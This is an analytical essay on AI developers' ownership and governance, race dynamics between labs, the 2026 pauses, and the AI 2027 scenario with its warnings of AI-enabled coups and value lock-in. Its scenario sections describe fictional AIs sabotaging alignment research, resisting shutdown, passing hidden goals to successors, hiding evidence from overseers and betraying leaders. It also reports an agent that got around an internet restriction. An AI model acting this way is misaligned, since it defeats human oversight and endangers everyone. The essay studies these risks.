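In 2023, OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* presented the cap on investors' returns as one way the company's structure encouraged a good outcome. Altman later said the cap had made sense when one AGI project looked likely to dominate, but not "in a world of many great AGI companies". He was assuming something close to Hanson's view of the future. If he is wrong and one project pulls far ahead, removing the cap matters a great deal. Suppose a takeoff made OpenAI worth $100 trillion. An investor who had put in $1 billion under the old 100-fold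 cap would get at most $100 billion, while a shareholder with 27% would own $27 trillion.

Microsoft held about 27% of OpenAI after the restructuring. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, held 26%, and employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. The Foundation appoints all the company's directors and can replace them at any time, so its power doesn't depend on its share of the stock.

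Under the new contract OpenAI (2025) announced, an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI. Microsoft's rights to models and products would last until 2032 and include models built after AGI. Microsoft could also pursue AGI itself. Under the next version, which OpenAI (2026) announced in April, Microsoft's licence is no longer exclusive. OpenAI will pay Microsoft a share of its revenue until 2030, up to a fixed total, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison takes this to mean that the AGI clause no longer applies.

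Under the 2019 arrangement, a sponsor's claims might have to end after AGI was achieved. The 2026 contract runs until a set date, which is easier to enforce but relies on courts, companies and revenue still working in the usual way in 2030 and 2032.

The attorneys general obtained 20 commitments in return for allowing the restructuring. On safety and security, the company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The Foundation's safety committee can require precautions and halt a model's release. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified in Musk's lawsuit against Altman in 2026 that the committee had formally asked for a delay twice and met no resistance.

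The Not For Private Gain coalition doubts that this oversight is strong enough. In September 2026 the committee consisted of part-time directors, with no dedicated staff that outsiders could identify. Everyone on the Foundation's board except Kolter also sat on the company's board, so if the Foundation's board wanted to overrule the company's, most of its directors would be overruling a board they also sat on. The coalition opposed the restructuring and is not neutral, but the overlap is a matter of record. OpenAI is also reportedly planning to sell shares to the public in 2027 or sooner, and the coalition wants it to confirm that the Foundation's powers would survive the sale.

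### A race between two teams

OpenAI's founders wanted somebody to beat Google. Two years before OpenAI was founded, *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) modelled how the wish to beat rivals affects safety. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s builds the first AI. That AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

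A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the rival. With e = 0 it doesn't care which team succeeds, and with e = 1 it considers a rival's success to be as bad as a disaster.

Take two teams with µ = 0.5 that know nothing about either side's capability and have the same safety level s. If one of them lowers its safety by 0.01:

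- Its chance of winning rises by 0.01 ÷ 0.5 = 0.02. Winning is worth s × e more to it than losing, so it gains 0.02 × s × e.
- It would have won half the time anyway, and those wins are now riskier. This costs it 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005.

With e = 1 and s = 0.5, the gain is 0.01 and the loss is 0.005, so both teams cut their safety. They stop at s = 0.25, where the gain and loss are equal. In general, n teams settle at s = µ ÷ (n × e), or at complete safety if that number is 1 or more.

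Armstrong and colleagues also solved the cases where each team knows its own capability and where everyone knows everyone's. Their formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams with µ = 0.5:

| Enmity | Teams know nobody's capability | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 83% | 83% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |
| 0.25 | 0% | 73% | 42% |

Suppose a disaster here means an AI that ignores both teams and their sponsors. The winner's s is then the same as q, the probability that the system ends up with its sponsor's goals. In the first column, this kind of disaster happens 75% of the time when enmity is 1 and 50% of the time when it is 0.5. Halving the sponsors' enmity would therefore prevent a third of these disasters, even though the AI in them ignores what either sponsor wanted.

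Sponsors in the model cut safety because they hope to win an AI that works. If they were certain that every AI would ignore them, they would gain nothing by winning and have no reason to hurry, so this belief could slow the race.

The least intuitive result is that information can give teams a reason to gamble, whether a team learns that it is weak or a leader learns that its rival is close behind. This gives some support to Anthropic's argument for keeping parts of METR's assessment private. But Armstrong and colleagues point out that secrecy can also hinder the trust and agreements between teams that would lower the risk. The teams in their model choose once, are equally hostile to one another and face no regulator, so the percentages are only illustrations.

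### The pauses of 2026

Developers slowed down several times in 2026. In August, OpenAI paused some training and testing when GPT-6 Astra approached the highest risk level for hacking in the company's safety rules. It restarted its largest training run on 28 August. According to the Press Trust of India and the Associated Press, OpenAI paused training, testing and tool use for its most capable models in late September after an agent got around an internet restriction, and said it would resume only with further safeguards. Anthropic said in a 31 August post that it had stopped external hacking tests and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks.

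The companies announced these pauses as their own decisions, in response to incidents or test results. The boards' part in them is unclear. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether OpenAI's safety committee had heard about the earlier security failures that led to the Hugging Face attack. On 27 June, OpenAI's staff linked suspicious activity to the tests but advised that stopping them "was not required".

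OpenAI had also promised in its written rules to add safeguards for models at the highest risk level before any model reached that level. It placed Astra there without having done so, and had to choose the precautions as it went along, much as it would in a fast takeoff.

In his 12 September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for a much longer delay. According to Moran (2026), in *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*, he believed that if developers spent an extra year or two on alignment research before models reached critical levels of ability, they could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace across the industry and cooperating between countries. Anthropic promised to accept evaluators whatever others did. Altman promised to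 do the same, the news agency ANI reported, but neither company committed to slowing down on its own for a year.

The US government could have made such a slowdown compulsory, but President Trump rejected the idea. On 29 September he vowed never to "stifle" AI, according to the Associated Press. That day he and six technology executives signed a legally non-binding accord on internal controls and outside auditors. California and Delaware had obtained much firmer commitments from OpenAI a year earlier, because OpenAI wanted something from them. Governments can't set conditions in this way on the start of a training run, because a developer doesn't need their permission for it.

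### Anthropic sells shares to the public

Anthropic listed its shares on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* points out that in June, three days after confidentially filing draft papers for the sale, the company had asked the world to preserve the option of a pause. The sale raised a record $81.3 billion. Six companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Google's parent Alphabet, put in a further $26 billion, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026).

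These shareholders have little formal power over Anthropic. Its seven founders jointly hold a single share with 50.1% of the votes on most matters. A Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose five trustees have no financial interest in the company, elects four of the seven directors. Amazon and Google each own stakes worth more than $100 billion, but International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* explains that the class of shares for such partners normally has no vote. If the number of founders in the arrangement stays below three for 90 days, their special share disappears after a 450-day transition, by which time a takeoff of a few months could already be over.

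Anthropic's spending commitments may restrict it more than its shareholders' votes do. The Tech Portal reports that it has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing power and infrastructure, with about $70 billion due within a year. It had almost $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, so it could probably afford a pause of several months even without the money from the share sale. But the remaining $825 billion or so equals about 12 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. Anthropic can pay it only if it keeps growing quickly, and some of the largest payments will go to Google and Amazon, which are also its investors.

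Anthropic's new shareholders are paying for a plan centered on "closing the loop", or recursive self-improvement, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. He reports Anthropic's claim that it will lose to its rivals otherwise. The prospectus also warns investors that AI could evolve beyond people's ability to understand and control it, according to Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic's IPO prospectus*. OpenAI's old notice to investors said that money might lose its meaning after AGI, while Anthropic's warning also covers loss of control.

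On the day of the listing, Amodei promised that Anthropic would take as long as necessary to be confident that its systems were safe. "We will not bend to either business or political pressure," he said in a statement quoted in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. The founders have the votes to keep this promise. But Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as ruling out a slowdown by Anthropic alone, so the promise may cover delaying a particular model that looks unsafe, but not slowing the overall pace.

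### Whether a single sponsor has a choice

Competition may leave any one sponsor with little power over the pace of development, because another investor can replace its money if it withdraws. Amazon, for example, planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI even before Microsoft gave up its exclusive licence, according to Directions on Microsoft (2026), a firm that analyses Microsoft's business. If a developer stops, its customers and researchers can move to a rival that continues.

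The race model shows roughly how strong this argument is. With e = 1, µ = 0.5 and no information, both teams settle at a safety level of 0.25, and the chance of disaster is 75%. If one sponsor insists on 0.35 and the rival doesn't react, the careful team's chance of winning falls from 50% to 32%, and the chance of disaster falls only to 1 − (0.32 × 0.35 + 0.68 × 0.25) ≈ 72%. The lowest risk the careful team can achieve alone is about 71%. If it insists on complete safety, it never wins, and the risk returns to 75%. Halving the enmity (e) on both sides would cut the risk to 50%.

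In the model, one careful sponsor can make a small difference, which can become large if other sponsors change too. In reality, a sponsor's restraint could have a larger effect if others copied it, as Altman copied Amodei's offer to admit evaluators. It could also have a smaller effect if several rivals were close together, because a careful team would then win less often.

Competition explains the sponsors' behaviour less well if the sponsors created that competition. Musk and Altman founded OpenAI because they did not want Google to win. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, partly because they disagreed with OpenAI about safety, and Musk founded xAI in 2023. Each group could argue that it would be more careful than the others, but in the model with e = 1, increasing the number of equally careful teams from two to five raises the risk from 75% to 90%.

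Some of the largest sponsors now back both OpenAI and Anthropic. Microsoft owns part of OpenAI and has bought shares in Anthropic, and Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest shareholders, planned a large investment in OpenAI. An investor in both companies loses less whichever one wins, so its enmity (e) should be lower, as Hanson suggested in 2008 when he wrote about firms that own shares in each other. But these investors don't control either company. Anthropic's founders and the OpenAI Foundation hold the deciding votes, under rules meant to protect safety from investor pressure. Those rules also limit the influence of the shareholders with the least reason to race.

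## The AI 2027 scenario and the possibility that a takeoff serves its sponsor

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), published in April 2025, is a scenario about OpenBrain, a fictional American company whose AI systems take over its research and become superintelligent by the end of 2027. The story has two endings. In one, the AI kills almost everyone, including the people who paid for it. In the other, it obeys, and a committee of ten to twenty people gains the power to rule the world. Nearly the same takeoff therefore either makes the sponsors' goals irrelevant or lets a few people impose theirs almost without limit, depending on whether the AI obeys.

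AI 2027 is intended as a forecast, not a recommendation. When it was published, its authors thought 2027 was the most likely year for AGI, though their median dates were somewhat later. They thought the events of 2027 could plausibly unfold up to about five times faster or slower than described.

### The takeoff at OpenBrain

Kokotajlo and colleagues measure AI's contribution with a research multiplier. A multiplier of 1.5 means OpenBrain makes as much progress on algorithms in one week as it would in 1.5 weeks without AI.

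| System | Date | Research multiplier | What people do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-1 | Early 2026 | 1.5, later 2 | Give it small, well-defined jobs |
| Agent-2 | January 2027 | 3 | Manage teams of AI systems |
| Agent-3 | March 2027 | 4, then 10 by June and 25 by August | Supply judgement about what to study, though by June most people can't usefully contribute |
| Agent-4 | September 2027 | 50 | Barely follow the work |

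If each multiplier holds until the next one starts, OpenBrain makes more than nine years' worth of algorithmic progress in the first nine months of 2027. About two-thirds of it comes in August and September.

The multiplier applies only to algorithmic progress, which AI 2027 estimates is about half of AI progress. The other half comes from computing power, which keeps growing at its usual rate, so a multiplier of 10 speeds up overall progress only about fivefold. In the scenario, limited computing power also slows algorithmic research. In March 2027 OpenBrain has the equivalent of 50,000 of the best human coders working at 30 times human speed, yet its algorithmic progress is only four times as fast as it would be without AI.

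People lose track of the research in stages. By April, checking one day of Agent-3's work takes them several days, so they rely on Agent-2 to help. Agent-3 also does much of its reasoning in long lists of numbers instead of English, so people can no longer follow it by reading its notes. In June the best human researchers still contribute, and research would slow by half without them, but they wake up each morning to another week's worth of progress. By September, three months before superintelligence, the staff know about as much about what the AI systems are doing as a board of directors knows about a company's daily work. Agent-3 is supposed to supervise Agent-4 but can't understand its internal language.

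OpenBrain has a document called the Spec, which lists the goals and rules it wants its systems to follow. But its training mostly rewards success at difficult tasks, and rewards honesty only where a grader can check it. Agent-3 learns to do what looks good to OpenBrain. Agent-4 ends up with a jumble of goals that amount to continuing AI research, gaining knowledge and influence, and avoiding shutdown. It secretly plans to give its successor, Agent-5, goals that serve Agent-4 instead of the ones in the Spec.

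OpenBrain's safety researchers find signs of this. When they add random noise to Agent-4, it gets better at some alignment research, as if it had been using part of its ability to sabotage the work. The evidence is not conclusive, and a Chinese rival called DeepCent is only two months behind. After a whistleblower tells the press, the government sets up an Oversight Committee of officials and company leaders, which must decide whether to keep using Agent-4.

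### The two endings

In the race ending of *AI 2027*, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. OpenBrain makes a few quick fixes that remove the warning signs but not the problem, and in November 2027 Agent-4 finishes Agent-5. Agent-5 gives excellent advice, makes its users rich and arranges for the committee to see only reassuring evidence. By the end of the year people have probably lost their last chance to regain control. It doesn't look that way to them, since diseases are disappearing, the economy is booming and early investors in the new AI-run industrial zones are trillionaires by late 2029. In mid-2030 a successor to Agent-5 decides that people are in the way and kills nearly all of them. Until then, for more than two years, investors judging by their returns would have thought the takeoff was serving them very well.

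In the slowdown ending, the committee votes 6–4 the other way. OpenBrain cuts the links between Agent-4's copies and brings in several dozen outside researchers. The copies contradict one another when questioned separately, and OpenBrain shuts them down. It then trains Safer-1, which has to reason in English. Safer-1 still has the wrong goals, but people can read its plans. Its research multiplier is 20, down from the 70 that Agent-4 had reached. Researchers compare Safer-1's thoughts with the Spec and use what they learn to develop a training method that gives Safer-2 the goals they intended. Superintelligence arrives in April 2028, four months later than in the race ending.

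The endings diverge at the committee's vote, but their outcomes differ because the slowdown ending assumes that people can give an AI the goals they choose, and confirm that they have done so, while they can still understand it. If the committee had voted to slow down and nobody had found a training method that worked, OpenBrain would have had a system it could watch but not trust while a rival was catching up. Speed makes little difference, since the human researchers in the slowdown ending can't keep up with Safer-4 in April 2028 either, and AI systems have written most of the tests that indicate it is safe. The first two premises of the argument about sponsors, speed and loss of control, are at least close to true in both endings. The third, that the system will have the wrong goals, is true only in the race ending.

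Kokotajlo and colleagues admit that the slowdown ending makes optimistic assumptions about alignment. They wrote the race ending first because it seemed most plausible to them. Then they looked for the most likely route from the same starting point to a future where people stay in control. The slowdown ending is therefore a guess about how success might happen, and gives little indication of how probable success is.

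In the slowdown ending, the goals of China's leaders also turn out not to matter. They know that their AI may be misaligned, but they order DeepCent to use a quick method because they are afraid of falling behind. In negotiations with Safer-4, the resulting system secretly offers to betray them in return for a share of the resources in space, and by 2030 it has helped to overthrow them. In the simple formula for the value of choosing a sponsor, q, the probability that the system ends up with its sponsor's goals, was the same for every sponsor. In this takeoff, one sponsor has a high q and the other has a q near zero, mostly because the first was willing to wait a few months and had more alignment experts.

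### How the scenario compares with events

AI Futures graded its own predictions for 2025 in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026). It estimated that measurable progress had been about 65% as fast as predicted, and thought most of its descriptive predictions were on schedule. The best score on a well-known programming test had reached 74.5% by mid-2025, compared with the predicted 85%. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion.

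The 65% figure comes from combining the predictions within each category, such as computing power, and then averaging the categories. Averaging all 15 predictions directly gives 75%. Averaging by category was meant to keep computing power, the subject of seven predictions, from dominating the result.

The scenario's takeoff begins in January 2027, 21 months after publication. If everything happens at 65% of the scenario's pace, those 21 months become 32, so the takeoff begins in December 2027 and lasts about 18 months instead of 12. After allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff, AI Futures put the takeoff between mid-2028 and mid-2030. Progress could still catch up with the original schedule, especially if each advance speeds up the next.

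The research multiplier was also behind, mainly because the authors had come to think that AI was helping less in early 2025 than they had assumed. A later reply from AI Futures (2026) argues that the grade may therefore be too harsh, since AI's contribution grew a lot during the year from a lower start. METR's assessment of Anthropic suggests that some of the gap has since closed. Its best guess implies that AI was multiplying Anthropic's overall progress by about 1.7 in October 2026. If algorithms account for half of progress, as in the scenario, this requires a research multiplier of 2.4, because 0.5 × 2.4 + 0.5 = 1.7. The scenario's research multiplier is about 1.9 at the end of 2026 and 3 in January 2027. METR's range is wide enough that Anthropic could be well ahead of the scenario or well behind it.

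These grading results all concern the speed premise. They provide almost no evidence about what goals the systems will have, which is the difference between the endings. One of the few relevant predictions was that the public would see no more incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024, when chatbots threatened or abused users unprompted. AI Futures lists a possible counterexample from 2025, when xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler", though users had partly provoked it.

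### Power without other people's cooperation

The slowdown ending puts Safer-4 under the control of the Oversight Committee, and some of the committee's members think about taking over the world. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) explains why such a plan might become realistic. Rulers have always needed other people, such as soldiers, officials and engineers, and those people can refuse, resign or tell a journalist. In 2023, for example, OpenAI's employees threatened to walk out. A sufficiently capable AI loyal to a few people could do the same work and would not refuse or quit.

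Suppose a plot needs 50 people, each with an independent 5% chance of refusing or exposing it. The chance that all of them go along with it is only 0.95^50 ≈ 8%. If AI reduces the number of people to five, the chance rises to 0.95^5 ≈ 77%. Adding copies of the AI doesn't lower the chance in the same way, because copies with the same training will probably all make the same choice.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar identify three risk factors:

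- **Open loyalty to leaders.** A head of government or a chief executive replaces staff with AI systems that obey the leader. Everybody can see this happening, and it may be legal.
- **Hidden loyalty.** A system appears to serve its users, the company and the law but actually serves a few people. If it also helps to build its successors, it might pass the loyalty on to them.
- **Exclusive access.** A small group has much more capable AI than anyone else, so nobody can match its planning, its political advice or its weapons.

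Open authority over an AI, secret loyalty and exclusive access can reinforce one another. *AI 2027* points out that a chief executive with open authority over the AI could order it to make the next generation secretly loyal. A fast takeoff makes exclusive access more likely, because a lead of a few months then means a much larger gap in ability.

The safeguards ensure that somebody can still refuse to help a group seize power, or discover the attempt. Developers can train systems to obey the law and to refuse to help with a coup or make unauthorised changes to the goals of future systems. Outside experts can test models for hidden loyalties. Companies can publish the principles that govern their systems' advice, and share powerful capabilities among several groups so that no faction has much better AI than the rest. Many people can monitor the most dangerous uses. In the slowdown ending,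 every change to the Spec needs the approval of the full committee, and all members can read one another's conversations with the AI. Making Safer-1 reason in English also helps, because it can expose planted loyalties as well as the AI's own plans.

Kokotajlo and colleagues argue that if developers can align an AI to particular people, they can very likely also align it to the rule of law, so whether they do is a political decision. This is almost the opposite of the argument that sponsors' goals don't matter. Successful alignment research lowers the risk from a system with goals of its own, but it makes the sponsor's goals matter more. By the formula used earlier, raising q from 0.1 to 0.9 makes the choice between two sponsors nine times as important.

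### Value lock-in

Even very powerful rulers have so far been temporary, because they die, their heirs want something different, or their supporters desert them. Value lock-in means that one set of values, or one group's power, becomes so secure that it could last indefinitely. In the slowdown ending, the Oversight Committee could probably achieve this if it chose to subvert democracy. It might instead give up its power, for example if some members warned Congress about the others. AI 2027 treats both outcomes as plausible.

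In *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued that AGI would make it technically possible to preserve a detailed set of values, and to run institutions that competently pursue them, for millions of years and perhaps trillions. A computer file doesn't age, and people or machines can make exact copies and compare them to find errors.

Suppose an AI has a 1% chance each year of an error that changes its goal. Its chance of keeping the goal for a thousand years is 0.99^1000 ≈ 0.004%. If three copies run instead, and once a year any copy that disagrees with the other two is restored, the goal changes only if at least two copies go wrong in the same year. The probability of that is 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.03% each year. The chance of keeping the goal for a thousand years is then about 74%, or above 99.9% with seven copies.

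The calculation assumes that the copies fail independently, so a flaw they all shared would invalidate it. It also applies only to a system that stays the same. During a takeoff, each generation has to pass its goals to a successor that works differently, and comparing copies can't show whether the successor understood those goals correctly. Lock-in is therefore easier once the rapid improvement is over, and it preserves whatever goals came through the takeoff, which could just as well be an AI's mistaken ones.

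An AI that simply obeys its sponsor would preserve the sponsor's power but still let the sponsor change its mind, while an AI with a permanent goal may keep pursuing it after the sponsor has stopped believing in it. In the slowdown ending, for example, the American and Chinese systems design a common successor that enforces their treaty, and this duty takes priority over any later order or attempt at retraining. America's leaders are pleased with the treaty, but they couldn't easily leave it if they changed their minds.

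MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, reject the "all or nothing" view, held by many people who expect superintelligence, that only alignment matters because an aligned superintelligence could solve every other problem. They expect AI to compress perhaps a century of technological progress into a few years, forcing people to make many decisions that are hard to reverse, such as who owns resources in space and what rights digital minds should have. They list takeover by the people who control a superintelligence as a separate danger from takeover by the AI. They also argue that people can't always leave these problems to a future AI. For example, if a small group has already seized power when good advice becomes available, the advice will help that group.

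### Whether the plan would work

A coup of this kind needs reliable alignment. A reply posted under *AI-Enabled Coups* points out that people who use AI to seize power have to trust it, because they can't easily bring in other people to control it. A misaligned system could then very easily keep the power for itself. If q is 0.5, half of the plots that overthrow a government end with the AI in charge instead of the plotters. Some of the would-be rulers in the slowdown ending hold back partly for this reason.

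Hidden loyalties might be especially unreliable. The experiments on emergent misalignment showed that narrow training can have broad effects. Training a system to deceive nearly everyone on behalf of a few people might also teach it to deceive those few, although nobody has shown that it would. OpenAI couldn't get GPT-6.1 Astra to stay reliably within its authorised scope, so anyone who tried to build a loyal superintelligence by similar methods would be taking an enormous risk. But this objection weakens as alignment improves, and every developer is trying to make its systems follow instructions more reliably.

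Rivals might also keep pace. The scenario put OpenBrain three to nine months ahead of its competitors, but AI Futures estimated in its grading that the real gap between the leading American companies was two months at most. With several equally strong systems in different hands, exclusive access would be hard to maintain. This protection depends on the speed of the takeoff. If the leader spends a two-month lead making algorithmic progress at 50 times the old pace, it ends up about eight years of old-pace progress ahead. Rivals can sometimes steal what they can't build, as China does in the scenario when it steals Agent-2. But competition between AI systems doesn't necessarily protect people. In the race ending, the American and Chinese systems avoid a war by making a deal at everyone else's expense.

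Governments may step in before any company gets that far. In the slowdown ending, the American government's intervention concentrates power further. The president uses the Defense Production Act, which gives him authority over industry for national defence, to shut down five trailing projects and sell most of their computers to OpenBrain. This raises the company's share of the world's computing power for AI from 20% to 50%. Officials take some of the company's influence for themselves, and the public gains little.

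Intervention could also spread power out, or give people time to do so. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote the scenario, helped write a report in July that recommends a verified slowdown agreed by the United States, China and other major powers. Several companies in several countries would develop superintelligence over perhaps a decade instead of a year. The plan is meant partly to reduce the concentration of power in countries and companies. So far the American government has preferred a voluntary accord, which would not stop a determined company or president.

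### Sponsors and developers after a takeoff

In the slowdown ending, the people who benefit most are mostly not the people who paid for the AI. The Oversight Committee consists of technology executives and government officials, with no seats for private investors. Many investors become enormously rich, but Kokotajlo and colleagues write that even the richest rank below the small circle that controls the AI. Money is useful because people will work for it and courts will protect it, but a group with a loyal army of machines doesn't need those workers or courts.

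The executives on the committee come from the developers. They include leaders of the companies that the president shut down, who gave up their projects in return for a place in the new structure. The government sponsors OpenBrain by paying it for defence work, and is the only sponsor that can use force. By the time superintelligence arrives, the developers and the government have more or less become one organisation, and the private sponsors are outside it.

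Real companies have already moved some way in this direction. Anthropic's founders and the OpenAI Foundation hold the deciding votes in their companies, although investors have supplied most of the money. Investors still have some influence because the companies need more money for computing power. In the scenario, OpenBrain is worth $10 trillion by February 2028 and is converting car factories to build robots, so a threat to withhold funding would have very little effect.

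The Spec is vague about whose orders the AI should follow, but it seems to give the company's leaders the highest authority. An investor that wanted its goals to count after a takeoff would have to get them into the Spec, or into laws that the AI obeys, while the company still needed the investor's money.
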